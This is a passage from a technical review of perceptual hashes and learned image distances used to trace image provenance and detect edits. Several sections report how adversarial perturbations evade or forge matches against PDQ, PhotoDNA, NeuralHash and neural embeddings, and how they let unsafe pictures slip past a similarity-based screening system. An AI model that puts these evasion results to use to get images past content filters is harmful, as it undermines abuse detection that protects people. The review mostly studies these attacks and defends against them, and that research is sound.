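The network's training pairs came from PSBattles. The researchers first removed forgeries that looked obviously different from their originals, which left 7,171 originals and 24,157 manipulated versions. For each pair, three people drew boxes around the altered regions. During training, software added random noise, blur, padding or warping to the images. The network had to output a blank heatmap for a harmlessly altered original and reproduce the human-drawn boxes for a manipulated one.

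The comparator also improved retrieval. A search network trained to treat forgeries as copies first selected 100 candidates from two million pictures, and the comparator then reordered them. Reordering raised the share of originals ranked first from 81% to 92% for manipulated pictures, and from 57% to 80% for manipulated pictures that had also undergone harmless changes. pHash reached 15% on the second group. The test measured only ranking and did not set a fixed false-match rate.

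The researchers scored each heatmap by dividing the area it shared with the human-drawn boxes by the total area covered by either. The comparator averaged 0.55. A pixel-difference map scored 0.15, or 0.23 after the same alignment. A detector that looked for signs of tampering without using the original scored 0.03, which shows how much the reference image helps.

Pixel difference did much better in the October 2026 benchmark, but that test used only mild compression, downscaling and cropping after the edit. The PSBattles images had also gone through strong noise, blur and changes in brightness, which a pixel-difference map marks as edits, so the method's success depends on mild processing. Kazempourradi and colleagues did not test the comparator because its developers have not released the code.

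The comparator's classifications were good but too error-prone to act on automatically. It wrongly classed 3.6% of harmless copies as manipulated and missed 11.5% of forgeries that had also undergone harmless changes. Suppose a service checks 10,000 copies, of which 100 are forgeries. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 89 forgeries and wrongly flag about 356 harmless copies, so about four out of five flags would be wrong.

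Severe image damage sometimes produced false marks, and poor alignment could hide an edit entirely. The heatmap is too coarse to separate several small edits because each cell covers 2% of the frame. The swapped face in the press photograph would fill only one or two cells.

In a separate study, people compared heatmaps from nine methods and chose the one that best summarised an edit. When the heatmaps showed clear outlines, they chose the comparator's in 85% of cases. Participants could see where the edit was, so the study did not test whether a heatmap helps people notice a forgery or judge it correctly.

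*SImProv* (2022) uses the same two-stage approach. It trains a search embedding on Photoshop edits as well as harmless changes, then produces a heatmap showing where the query image differs from the retrieved original.

### Hashes designed to detect tampering

Another approach is to make the hash react to tampering, so that a forged copy does not match the original. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2021) argue in *OSCAR-Net* that ordinary perceptual hashes often fail to detect small alterations but react to harmless noise or padding.

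OSCAR-Net first finds the objects in an image. It then describes the appearance, shape and position of each object and its relation to every other object. A neural network combines these descriptions with features of the whole image into a 64-bit hash.

The training uses a contrastive loss like SSCD's to pull harmlessly altered versions of an image together, but it also pushes manipulated versions away as if they were unrelated pictures. The search network in *Deep Image Comparator* instead learns to place manipulated versions close to the original. Three researchers worked on both projects.

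Nguyen and colleagues used the quarter of PSBattles forgeries that were hardest to tell from their originals, and added 100,000 unrelated pictures to the registry. In one test, the system accepted a match only if the original's hash was among the ten closest and distinctive points in the two images lined up.

| Hash | Forgeries matched to their originals | Harmless copies missed |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR-Net | 3.9% | under 1% |
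| Ordinary network with the same training | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| GreedyHash, an earlier deep hash | 19.4% | 75.9% |
| Colour hash | 52.5% | 81.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on pairs of originals and forgeries, since an ordinary network trained this way did nearly as well as the one that analyses objects.

A harder test required the original to rank first for harmless copies and not to rank first for forgeries. It combined the two success rates into a score with a maximum of 0.5. OSCAR-Net scored 0.365 with 100,000 unrelated pictures and 0.295 with four million. If a hash did equally well on both tasks, those scores would mean success rates of 73% and 59% respectively. OSCAR-Net is therefore much less reliable when a service uses only the closest hash.

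This approach prevents a service from attaching genuine credentials to a forged picture, and it needs only a short stored code. But a forgery produces the same result as an unregistered picture. Someone who looks up the face-swapped handshake would learn only that there was no match, whereas a comparator could show the original with the altered face marked. A service that can store its originals gives users more information by retrieving and comparing them.

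Tests of other tamper-detecting hashes can be very small. *Perceptual Robust Hashing for Color Images with Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) tested its hash on six photographs in which someone had inserted, deleted, replaced or modified something, such as a boat or a bird. All six distances exceeded the threshold of 740, ranging from 866, only 17% above it, to 3,675. Six photographs are too few to estimate an error rate.

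*SmartHash* (Samanta and Jain, 2024) presents a perceptual hash for both tampering detection and authentication. Samanta's thesis, *Toward a Generalizable Perceptual Hashing Framework for Image Manipulation Detection* (2025), uses this hash in eWitness, a blockchain application that registers images when a camera captures them. Samanta concludes that no single threshold is practical for all images, especially when the edits are subtle. The thesis instead estimates how likely each result is for each class of image pair, and assigns a pair to the class for which its result is most likely. This method also works with other hashes, including pHash, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash.

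For example, suppose 2% of harmless copies and 8% of tampered copies have a distance of 20 bits. The method would class a pair at that distance as tampered, but if harmless copies are 100 times as common as tampered ones, about 96% of the pairs at that distance are harmless. Reporting probabilities would show this uncertainty, but it would not distinguish a crop from a face swap if both produce the same distance and the system has no other information.

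In *Deep Learning-based Dual Watermarking for Image Copyright Protection and Authentication*, Padhi, Tiwari and Ali (2025) embed a perceptual hash and a cryptographic hash in the image as an invisible watermark. A recipient could then compare the embedded perceptual hash with one computed from the received image, without consulting a registry. The comparison still has to tolerate compression, so it may also miss small harmful edits.

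### Perceptual hashes in deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector usually has no original image to compare a face with. Compression makes detection harder because it can erase the traces of a forgery or leave marks that resemble them. Lu and Lin use perceptual hashing to make an existing detector less sensitive to compression.

The method computes a hash from the detector's own features, using the median as the cut-off. The detector trains on real images, fake images and JPEG versions of both. An additional penalty applies when a real image and its JPEG version have different hashes, or when real and fake images have similar ones. The penalty ignores pairs of unrelated images with the same label, since two real photographs of different people need not have similar hashes.

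The penalty converts the number of matching bits minus the number of differing bits, *m*, into a probability that two images belong to the same class:

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

When two 8-bit codes differ in 3 bits, *m* is 5 − 3 = 2 and the probability is 0.88. When they differ in 5 bits, *m* is 3 − 5 = −2 and the probability is 0.12. Training combines this penalty with the detector's usual one. The finished detector does not search a registry of hashes.

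Lu and Lin added the method to a detector called MADD and used three video datasets: FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and the Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset. They trained on one dataset at a time and tested on all three, before and after JPEG compression at quality 10 and simulated social-network processing. The modified detector generally scored higher than the original MADD, and in several cases much higher.

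Lu and Lin call these results preliminary and present them as bar charts without exact values. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the hash, so part of the gain may come from training the detector on compressed images.

### From an edit map to a judgement of harm

Even a perfect edit map shows only where a picture changed. The map for an edit that blurs a bystander's face to protect their privacy may look just like the map for one that replaces a minister in a photo, because both edits can cover the same area and change the pixels by the same amount. To tell whether an edit is harmful, a person or another program has to recognise what was there before and what replaced it.

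Trained comparators and hashes have this problem too, because their developers define harmless changes as a list of operations. OSCAR-Net's training treats mirroring and colour enhancement as harmless. But mirroring reverses the text on a banner, and changing the colour matters if the picture is evidence of which team's shirt someone wore.

*EviScene* (2026), a system for checking the factual accuracy of images, separates observation from judgement. A model compares the image with a reference found by search and describes visible additions, removals and modifications. It is told to provide only evidence and leave the final fact-check to a later step. It is also told to treat crops, compression, watermarks and colour shifts as benign "unless they clearly alter factual content". This exception lets the model consider meaning, which a fixed list of harmless changes cannot do, but the result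 then depends on how well the model understands the scene.

Deciding whether a change is harmful also requires information from outside the two images. A newspaper, for example, may forbid retouching in news photographs but allow it in advertisements. A classifier trained on a platform's rules can make routine decisions, although an attacker may perturb the image to fool it too. A person can review unclear or serious cases. Both the classifier and the reviewer need the caption as well as the edit map, because if someone posts an unedited photograph of a handshake and claims that it shows a different meeting, every distance is zero and the edit map is blank.

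## How both distances respond to deliberate perturbation

Deliberate perturbation partly reverses the ranking of the methods. Learned distances recognise ordinary copies best, but an attacker who knows the network can nearly always defeat them. PDQ resists faint perturbations for longer, and forging a match against it is much harder.

### Evasion when the attacker knows the algorithm

Kazempourradi and colleagues attacked the image methods in their October 2026 benchmark, using 100 registered product photographs for each test. They let each pixel value change by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels on the scale from 0 to 255. They counted an evasion only if the real software, given the finished image file, no longer matched it to the registered photograph at the threshold for one false match in 10 million pairs.

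When changes were capped at 2 grey levels, the attacks succeeded on every image against SSCD, OpenCLIP, the smaller DINOv2, the keyed projection of DINOv2 and the ISC21 winner. The perturbed copy of the handshake photograph has changes of this size and looks identical to the original. PDQ failed on 22% of images at 2 grey levels, 56% at 4 and 97% at 8, so evading it takes a somewhat stronger perturbation.

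Other hashes did worse than PDQ. At 2 grey levels, pHash failed on 74% of images and the ISCC code on 81%. The threshold for pHash is close to zero, so flipping a few bits is probably enough to evade it. The ISCC code is vulnerable because it trims uniform borders. A faint pattern on a white background can switch the trimming on or off, which changes the part of the picture that the code describes.

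Sun and colleagues tested eight deep hashes on everyday photographs and AI-generated images, and their results show that the weakness isn't limited to product photographs. The table gives the results for hashes without any added defence. Sun and colleagues capped the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, and averaged the attack results over three caps, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's.

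| Deep hash | Evaded, white-box | Evaded, black-box | Missed after ordinary edits | Unrelated pairs matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 100% | 73.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| NeuralHash | 100% | 35.2% | 0% | 0% |
| HybridHash | 100% | 22.0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| SimDINO | 100% | 16.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| DINOHash | 100% | 15.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| ViT2Hash | 100% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| C-PDNA | 94.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 5.9% |
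| C-PDQ | 94.7% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Each hash missed fewer than 1% of images after ordinary edits, but white-box attacks defeated each one at least 94% of the time. The largest perturbation cap allows visible damage, but an average success rate of 100% across caps means every attack also succeeded at the smallest cap.

The zeros in the black-box column may not all reflect robustness. C-PDNA and C-PDQ come from a project that trains hashes to resist perturbation, but C-PDQ matched every pair of unrelated images in this test, which would make it hard to evade even without that training.

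### Why faint patterns have large effects

A neural network's embedding changes gradually as the pixels change. This helps recognition because a slightly compressed or recoloured copy gets nearly the same embedding as the original. But it also lets anyone who has the network calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the similarity, and then choose changes whose effects add up.

A 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 values. Suppose changing any one of them by one grey level moves the cosine similarity by a millionth. If noise moves every value up or down by 2 levels at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the similarity typically changes by about 0.0008. If an attacker chooses the direction of each 2-level change, the effects add up to 0.30, which is enough to cross most thresholds. The two altered images look much the same to a person. Real networks are not this regular,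 but the example shows how the similarity can barely change under noise and still change a lot under a much weaker adversarial pattern.

Small perturbations affect PDQ less because its averaging removes most fine patterns. Changing each pixel by at most 2 grey levels can shift the 64×64 version by only about 2 levels. To exceed the usual threshold of 31 bits, that shift has to push 32 coefficients across the median. In some images, many coefficients are close to the median and a small perturbation is enough, while other images need a larger one. This fits the steady rise in PDQ's failures as the perturbation grows from 2 to 8 grey levels.

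Deep hashes also have some protection because an attacker has to flip many bits. Singhi and colleagues found them generally more robust to attack than classifiers, whose answer can change as soon as one output exceeds another.

### Attackers without access to the algorithm

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested black-box attacks by designing perturbations to fool DINOv2, SSCD and OpenCLIP together, then checking how well they transferred to each method. When capped at 8 grey levels, the perturbations evaded SSCD and every version of DINOv2 in the benchmark. Only 10% evaded the ISC21 winner, although it was trained on edited copies much as SSCD was. None evaded PDQ or a 256-bit version of pHash.

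The perturbations probably fail to transfer to these hashes for the same reason that PDQ resists direct attack. They exploit details that the networks respond to, and the hashes average most of those details away. The ISCC code again did badly because of its border trimming, failing on about half of the images at every cap.

A test on 30 video clips produced a similar result. Perturbations designed to evade DINOv2 and SSCD succeeded against both networks on every clip at 4 grey levels, but all four video hashes still matched every clip at both 4 and 8 grey levels.

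Keeping the choice of model secret may do little to protect a learned distance. Many services use public networks, and an attacker who guesses the right one is in nearly the same position as someone with full access. Keying the projection with a secret seed does not solve this problem. Perturbations designed on the public DINOv2 also evaded the keyed version, because they move the embedding so far that many bits flip whatever the seed is.

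PDQ's resistance to transferred perturbations has limited value on its own, because anyone willing to lose the edges of a picture can defeat PDQ by cropping. The resistance matters most when the copy must look exactly like the original.

### Forged matches

Kazempourradi and colleagues also tried to make unrelated images match chosen photographs in the registry. An attempt counted as a success only if the chosen photograph became the best match among all 98,985 references and passed the threshold. This test used a threshold of one false match per million pairs, which is looser than the one they used for evasion, so the success rates would be the same or lower at the stricter threshold.

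| Method | Evaded at 2 grey levels | Forged matches |
|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 100% | 87% at 4 levels, 100% at 8 |
| SSCD | 100% | 60% at 4 levels, 97% at 8 |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 100% | 36% at 8 levels |
| OpenCLIP | 100% | 5% at 8 levels |
| PDQ | 22% | 6% at 16 levels |
| ISCC code | 81% | 4% at 16 levels |

Forging a match is harder than evasion because the attacker has to make an image resemble a specific target, not just differ from the original. The difference is especially large for PDQ. To evade a threshold of 31 bits, an attacker can flip whichever 32 bits are easiest to change. Two unrelated PDQ hashes differ in about 128 bits, so forging a match requires flipping at least 97 of those bits without changing the bits that already match. A perturbation cap of 16 grey levels was rarely enough for this, even though it permits much more visible damage.

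The two methods that best recognised ordinary copies were also the easiest to fool with forged matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute this to smoothness. A copy detector has to give similar embeddings to many versions of one photograph, so its similarity score changes gradually over a wide range of pictures. An attacker can follow that change from an unrelated picture towards the target.

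Smoothness doesn't fully explain the order in the table, since DINOv2 and OpenCLIP were just as easy to evade as the copy detectors. The match threshold probably matters too. OpenCLIP's strict threshold requires a forged image to be closer to its target than many genuine products are. SSCD can use a more lenient threshold, and its embeddings are more spread out, so fewer other references lie near the target. SSCD also learned to match partial copies, so a forged image may not need to reproduce all of the target's features as the network encodes them.

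These tests used fairly simple attacks on small samples. A more capable attacker could do better, so the low rates for PDQ and the ISCC code are not upper limits. Even for the same attack, an observed rate of 6% in 100 images is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%.

### What a stored code reveals

To test whether stored codes could be turned back into pictures, Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a network on the codes of the 100,000 unregistered distractor photographs. The network then produced a 64×64-pixel thumbnail from the code of each of the 5,000 registered photographs. Thumbnails made from embeddings had recognisable colours, layouts and types of object. For DINOv2, their average LPIPS distance from the real thumbnails was 0.183, compared with 0.539 for a plain average of all the images.

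The researchers then used each thumbnail as a query to test whether it would retrieve its original from among the 5,000. Random guessing would succeed 0.02% of the time.

| Stored code | Correct original found |
|---|---|
| OpenCLIP embedding | 1.9% |
| DINOv2 embedding | 1.7% |
| SSCD embedding | 0.9% |
| Keyed projection of DINOv2, attacker has the key | 0.8% |
| PDQ hash | 0.2% |
| Keyed projection of DINOv2, attacker has a wrong key | 0.0% |

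These rates are low because catalogues contain many similar products. A blurry thumbnail of a white mug, for example, fits dozens of them. But even knowing that a picture shows a white mug may be too much for privacy. PDQ reveals less than the embeddings, as expected of a 256-bit code, but still identifies originals about ten times as often as guessing.

The secret key clearly hindered inversion, although it did nothing to stop evasion. With the wrong key, the network produced only something close to the average image. With the right key, it identified originals about half as often as it did from the full DINOv2 embedding, so the protection depends on keeping the key secret. The test covered one inversion method, and Kazempourradi and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove inversion without the key is impossible.

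Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. They tried to reconstruct images of handwritten digits, celebrity faces, animals and vehicles from their hashes. Only PhotoDNA hashes, the longest of the three at 1,152 bits, gave partial reconstructions, and only of digits and faces. The people in the reconstructed faces were not recognisable.

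Madden and colleagues attribute the partial success to the regular layout of such images. A network that has learned what a centred face looks like can generate a plausible one from little information in the hash. The regular layout of product photographs may also have helped the inversion in the October 2026 benchmark.

The two studies also measured different things. A reconstruction can be useless to a human viewer and still contain enough information to narrow down the original. Some information also leaks without any reconstruction. Earlier studies cited by Madden and colleagues found that the kind of object in an image could often be identified from its NeuralHash code, though another study found that PhotoDNA hashes resisted this kind of classification.

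### Attacks on LPIPS and DreamSim

An attack on LPIPS or DreamSim succeeds when the metric's output changes but a person's judgement would not. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested attacks of this kind on BAPPS, a dataset of human choices about which of two distorted patches is closer to the original. They kept only the 12,227 examples on which all five people had chosen the same patch. They then added a faint perturbation to the patch that the metric rated closer to the original, and checked whether the metric now rated the other one closer.

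The table gives the share of judgements that the attacks overturned, among those where the metric originally agreed with people. One attack changed pixel values across the whole patch by at most about 4 grey levels. The other changed only one of the patch's 4,096 pixels.

| Metric | Overturned by a faint pattern | Overturned by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 66% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
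| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| Pixel-by-pixel distance | 24% | 43% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS matches human judgments more often than the plain pixel-by-pixel distance on normal images, but it was much easier to mislead with a faint pattern. The pixel distance cannot change much when the pixels hardly change. DISTS was as robust as the pixel distance to the faint pattern but not to the single-pixel change, so no metric was robust in both tests.

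A metric's judgements were even easier to overturn when they differed from people's. The two distances were usually close in those cases, so a small perturbation changed which was smaller.

Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the faint patterns were imperceptible, but did not run a study with viewers. They also assumed that people would not notice a single changed pixel, which is doubtful for a bright dot on a plain background. The faint-pattern results are therefore better evidence of a mismatch with human vision than the single-pixel results.

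Perturbations also transferred between metrics. In tests starting from 2,726 examples that had misled LPIPS with AlexNet, the strongest combined perturbation overturned 43% of the correct judgements by LPIPS with VGG, 33% by DISTS and 26% by SSIM. It changed the judgement of the pixel-by-pixel distance in only 12% of cases. As in the copy-detection tests, perturbations transferred best between methods built on similar networks.

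*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo et al., 2023) found a similar weakness in DreamSim and proposed a more robust metric. DreamSim normally agreed with 96.2% of the human judgements in NIGHTS, but a tiny perturbation of the reference image reduced this to 46.3%. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, the change would amount to about a third of a grey level per colour value. Doubling the perturbation reduced agreement to 16.7%, and doubling it again reduced agreement to 0.9%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

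Combining several networks did not protect DreamSim. Under the smallest perturbation, a DINO network tuned on the same judgements agreed with people 81.9% of the time, OpenCLIP 72.3%, and the original CLIP 29.9%. DreamSim joins the embeddings of all three, so an attacker can distort the overall distance by exploiting the most fragile network.

In a second test, the researchers measured the DreamSim distance between each of 500 photographs and its perturbed copy. The average rose from 0 to about 0.6, a distance typical of pictures with different content.

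*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* later confirmed the weakness with stronger tests. DreamSim's agreement on NIGHTS fell to 0.5% when each pixel value could change by up to 4 grey levels. On BAPPS it fell from 73.1% to zero.

The same paper shows the possible effect on screening, using a system that classed each picture as safe, unsafe or borderline by finding the most similar of 1,500 labelled examples. The attacks could change pixel values by up to 8 grey levels, and the attacker knew the network but not the labelled examples. The table gives the share of unsafe pictures that the system still classed as unsafe.

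| Distance | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 95.6% | 5.4% |
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| DINO | 86.8% | 12.7% |

The attack also worked in the other direction. With DreamSim, the system classed 96.0% of perturbed safe pictures as unsafe, up from 3.6%.

Although CLIP failed here, it resisted forged matches, with an attack on OpenCLIP succeeding for only 5% of images at the same cap. Forging a match takes more precision because the altered image has to be closer to one particular photograph than to any other and pass a strict threshold. In the screening test, an unsafe picture only had to be closer to any one of 500 safe examples than to the rest. A network that resists forged matches can therefore still be easy to fool about what kind of image it is given.

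### The dispute over deployed hashes

Researchers disagree about how well the hashes that companies have deployed or planned to deploy resist evasion. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) reported in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* that attackers without access to an algorithm's internals could make over 99.9% of images escape detection while preserving their content. They also reported that loosening the detection threshold enough to make this harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day. Madden and colleagues argued that such criticism overlooked realistic limits on attackers, and concluded that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash show "notable robustness".

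Madden and colleagues tested 100 photographs with several black-box attacks. They limited the visible damage and the number of trial images the attacker could submit. An evasion counted only if at least 30% of the hash bits changed, and a forged match only if fewer than 10% of the bits differed from the target's. The table shows the success rate of the best attack on each hash.

| Hash | Evasion | Forged match |
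|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 92% | 0% |
| NeuralHash | 28% | 0% |
| PDQ | 1% | 0% |

These figures support the paper's conclusion for forged matches and, within its limits, for evasion of PDQ, but not for PhotoDNA. In an earlier study that Madden and colleagues cite, attacks evaded PhotoDNA on 90% of images. Madden and colleagues' best attack did slightly better while allowing half the damage and a sixth as many trial images, so their results make PhotoDNA look weaker than the earlier study did. One reservation is that they compared PhotoDNA codes bit by bit, whereas reconstructions of the system compare larger numbers.

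Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of threshold. For PDQ, a change of 30% means 77 bits, but services usually count two images as a match only if their hashes differ by at most 31 bits. An altered image at a distance of 50 bits would escape such a service, yet Madden and colleagues would count the attack as a failure. They chose 30% because most pairs of different images are at least that far apart. An attack that reaches 30% makes the altered image's hash look unrelated to the original's, but an evader only needs to exceed the service's threshold.

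Madden and colleagues' criticism of the earlier work is stronger for forged matches. One study reported success against PDQ on every image, but it counted any forged hash within 30% of the target as a match. A service with a threshold of 31 bits would reject many of those hashes. Madden and colleagues used a limit of 10%, or about 25 bits, which is much closer to practice.

The attacker's access explains another part of the difference. Madden and colleagues allowed at most 5,000 trial images per attack. They cite an earlier result where attackers evaded PDQ on 73% of images under the same limits on hash distance and visible damage, but with up to 1,600 times as many trials. PDQ's low failure rate in the newer tests therefore depends heavily on how many trials an attacker gets. A service can limit trials when it computes the hashes on its own servers, but not when the software runs on the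 user's device.

Madden and colleagues tested only black-box attacks because, they say, the algorithms are proprietary. This is true of PhotoDNA but not of PDQ, and researchers also have a copy of NeuralHash, although Apple has since changed the algorithm. For PDQ, the white-box results in the October 2026 benchmark are a more realistic guide to what a skilled attacker can do.

How much an attacker may alter an image matters less than the other two factors, at least for PDQ. In the October 2026 benchmark, attackers with full access evaded PDQ on 97% of images while changing no pixel value by more than 8 grey levels. Madden and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 on a per-pixel measure, which is about 25 grey levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Some earlier attacks had used changes two to four times as large, which may be too large for the altered picture to remain a convincing copy.

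## Making the distances harder to fool

Researchers can test a defence by attacking it and reporting how often the attacks fail, but a better attack may still succeed. Alternatively, they can prove that no attack can change the match decision with a perturbation smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius.

Proofs often limit the total size of a perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image by one grey level gives a total size of about 1.5.

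### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacks while it learns. Each training step searches for the perturbation that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to give the right answer on the perturbed image.

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, applied this to LPIPS. Ordinary LPIPS training predicts which of two distorted patches, *x*₀ or *x*₁, people find closer to an original *x*. R-LPIPS makes the same prediction after perturbing one of the patches:

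minimise over *w* and *g*: the largest value of loss[*g*(*d*(*x*, *x*₀ + δ), *d*(*x*, *x*₁)), *h*] over all allowed perturbations δ

Here *d* is the LPIPS distance with channel weights *w*, *g* is the small network that turns two distances into a prediction, and *h* is the human judgement.

In a test on BAPPS, the attacker could change the pixel values of one patch by up to 8 grey levels. Averaged over the six test sets, the attack lowered LPIPS's agreement with people from 69.8% to 59.9%, and R-LPIPS's from 69.2% to 62.4%. R-LPIPS's advantage under attack was therefore only 2.5 points, and the attack was probably weak. Ghildyal and Liu overturned 78% of LPIPS's correct judgements with changes about half as large, so R-LPIPS might do much worse against a stronger attack.

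The researchers also perturbed whole photographs by up to 13 grey levels. Nearly all of the perturbed photographs had an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from their originals, while the R-LPIPS distances stayed far below 0.5, even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS directly. But the two metrics have different channel weights and therefore different scales. Dividing every LPIPS weight by ten would also keep its distances below 0.5 without making it more robust.

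A later metric built on CLIP gives much clearer gains. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* trains a new copy of CLIP's image network so that its embedding of a perturbed image stays close to the original network's embedding of the clean image. This needs no labels or human judgements. The resulting network, R-CLIP, can then be trained further on the judgements in NIGHTS. The table gives the paper's results for one version, with attacks of up to 4 grey levels.

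| Network | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| R-CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| CLIP tuned on NIGHTS | 95.4% | 0.0% | 71.2% | 0.0% |
| R-CLIP tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on normal images, but here it improved or preserved agreement with human judgments. One likely reason is that it makes the embedding less sensitive to faint patterns that people don't notice. On BAPPS, however, even the best version did worse under attack than random guessing. The two patches in a BAPPS example are often so similar that a small change in either distance reverses their order.

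R-CLIP was also more robust than competing metrics when used to screen images. Under attacks of up to 8 grey levels, it detected about 75% of unsafe pictures, while the other metrics detected fewer than 40%.

R-CLIP might weaken privacy, because someone who obtained a registry of its embeddings could find them easier to turn back into pictures than ordinary CLIP embeddings. The researchers started from a grey image and repeatedly changed it to bring its embedding closer to that of a chosen photograph. With ordinary CLIP this produced only noise, but with R-CLIP it produced a recognisable version of the photograph.

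#### Why DINOHash first collapsed

Singhi and colleagues first trained DINOHash to give an image and its perturbed copy the same hash. The network met this goal perfectly by giving every image the same hash, which made the hashes useless for telling images apart. They then froze a copy of the original network and trained the new one to give each perturbed image the hash that the frozen copy gave the clean image. The frozen copy's hashes differ from image to image, so a constant hash no longer met the goal.

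A bit can only jump between 0 and 1, so training cannot improve it gradually. The researchers instead trained the 96 numbers whose signs become the bits. They ran 20,000 training steps on batches of 256 images, with perturbations of up to 8 grey levels. A second term in the loss, with a weight of 500, kept the hashes of clean images close to their old values.

DINOHash scored 62.0% under attacks of up to 4 grey levels and 64.8% under attacks of up to 8, while NeuralHash scored at most 0.1%. The paper doesn't define these percentages, although higher is clearly better. A larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the score should not rise with the limit. The increase suggests that the attack missed the most damaging perturbations.

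Sun and colleagues later evaded DINOHash on every image. Even their smallest perturbations, if spread evenly, would change each pixel value by about 11 grey levels, which is more than DINOHash's training covered.

White-box tests like these are realistic for provenance services. *ARIA* (2022) points out that C2PA recommends computing perceptual hashes on users' devices for privacy, which gives an attacker access to the whole model. *ARIA* also presents an earlier defence for networks that trace images to their source.

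### Limiting how far a distance can move

A network's design can limit its sensitivity without any attack during training. A function *f* is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input:

‖*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

Ghazanfari and colleagues built LipSim from layers that each obey this limit, so the whole network obeys it too. LipSim then shortens each embedding to length 1 and uses cosine distance, *d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *f*(*x*)·*f*(*y*). If someone perturbs *x* by δ, the change in distance is:

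|*d*(*x* + δ, *y*) − *d*(*x*, *y*)| = |(*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*))·*f*(*y*)| ≤ ‖*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*)‖ × ‖*f*(*y*)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The second follows from the Lipschitz limit and the fact that *f*(*y*) has length 1.

If a copy has a distance of 0.1 from its reference and the match threshold is 0.4, no perturbation with a total size below 0.3 can stop the copy from matching its reference. A perturbation of size 0.3 spread evenly over a 224×224 image would change each value by only a fifth of a grey level.

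LipSim returns no answer if an embedding is shorter than 1, because stretching it to length 1 could increase its distance from another embedding, while shortening a longer one cannot. No embedding was that short on NIGHTS.

For judgements about which of two images, *x*₀ or *x*₁, is closer to *x*, the certified radius is:

*R* = (difference between the two distances) / ‖*f*(*x*₀) − *f*(*x*₁)‖

If the distances are 0.3 and 0.5 and the embeddings of *x*₀ and *x*₁ are 0.5 apart, *R* is 0.4. Calculating *R* takes almost no extra time because the metric already computes the embeddings it uses.

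LipSim was trained to imitate DreamSim's embeddings and then trained on NIGHTS. On NIGHTS, it matched 85.6% of human judgements, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim. Under attacks with a total size of 3, or about two grey levels per value, LipSim still matched 61.8%, while DreamSim matched less than 1%.

For the same version of LipSim, the proof covers much less, certifying a correct answer for 35.4% of judgements at a radius of 0.28 and 11.2% at 0.42. Training LipSim to separate the two distances more widely raised the share certified at 0.42 to 23.5%, but lowered agreement on clean images to 82.9%.

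R-CLIP tuned on NIGHTS agreed with people more often than LipSim, both on clean images (95.3%) and under attacks with a total size of 3 (81.6%). LipSim's advantage is its guarantee, but this covers only very small perturbations and lowers agreement with people on clean images by about 10 percentage points.

### Proving a hash robust during training

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, a paper from the USENIX Security conference, trained hashes with a proof in mind. They started with a neural network that learns to reproduce the output of PDQ, PhotoDNA or NeuralHash, then added three penalties:

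- An anti-evasion penalty reduces the furthest that any allowed perturbation could move an image's hash from its target value.
- An anti-collision penalty applies when perturbation could bring the hashes of two different images within the match threshold.
- A functionality penalty keeps the calculated limits stable early in training and then fades to zero.

The software calculates these limits by following a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Yang and colleagues give the example of a network that multiplies its input by 2, 3 and 4 in turn, replacing negative numbers with 0 after each of the first two steps. If the input can lie anywhere from −1 to 2, the first step gives −2 to 4, which becomes 0 to 4. The second gives 0 to 12, and the last gives 0 to 48. The midpoint of the input range, 0.5, has an output of 12, so no allowed perturbation can move the output by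 more than 36, which proves that evasion is impossible if the match threshold is 40.

In larger networks, such ranges can become far too wide. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, *x* − *x* is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Errors like this accumulate from layer to layer, so a network that resists every known attack may still be impossible to certify. CertPHash's training favours networks whose calculated ranges stay narrow.

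The next table gives the share of photographs for which Yang and colleagues proved that evasion was impossible. All three networks learned to imitate PhotoDNA.

| Training | Up to 2 grey levels | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 97.4% | 40.7% | 0.01% |
| CertPHash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

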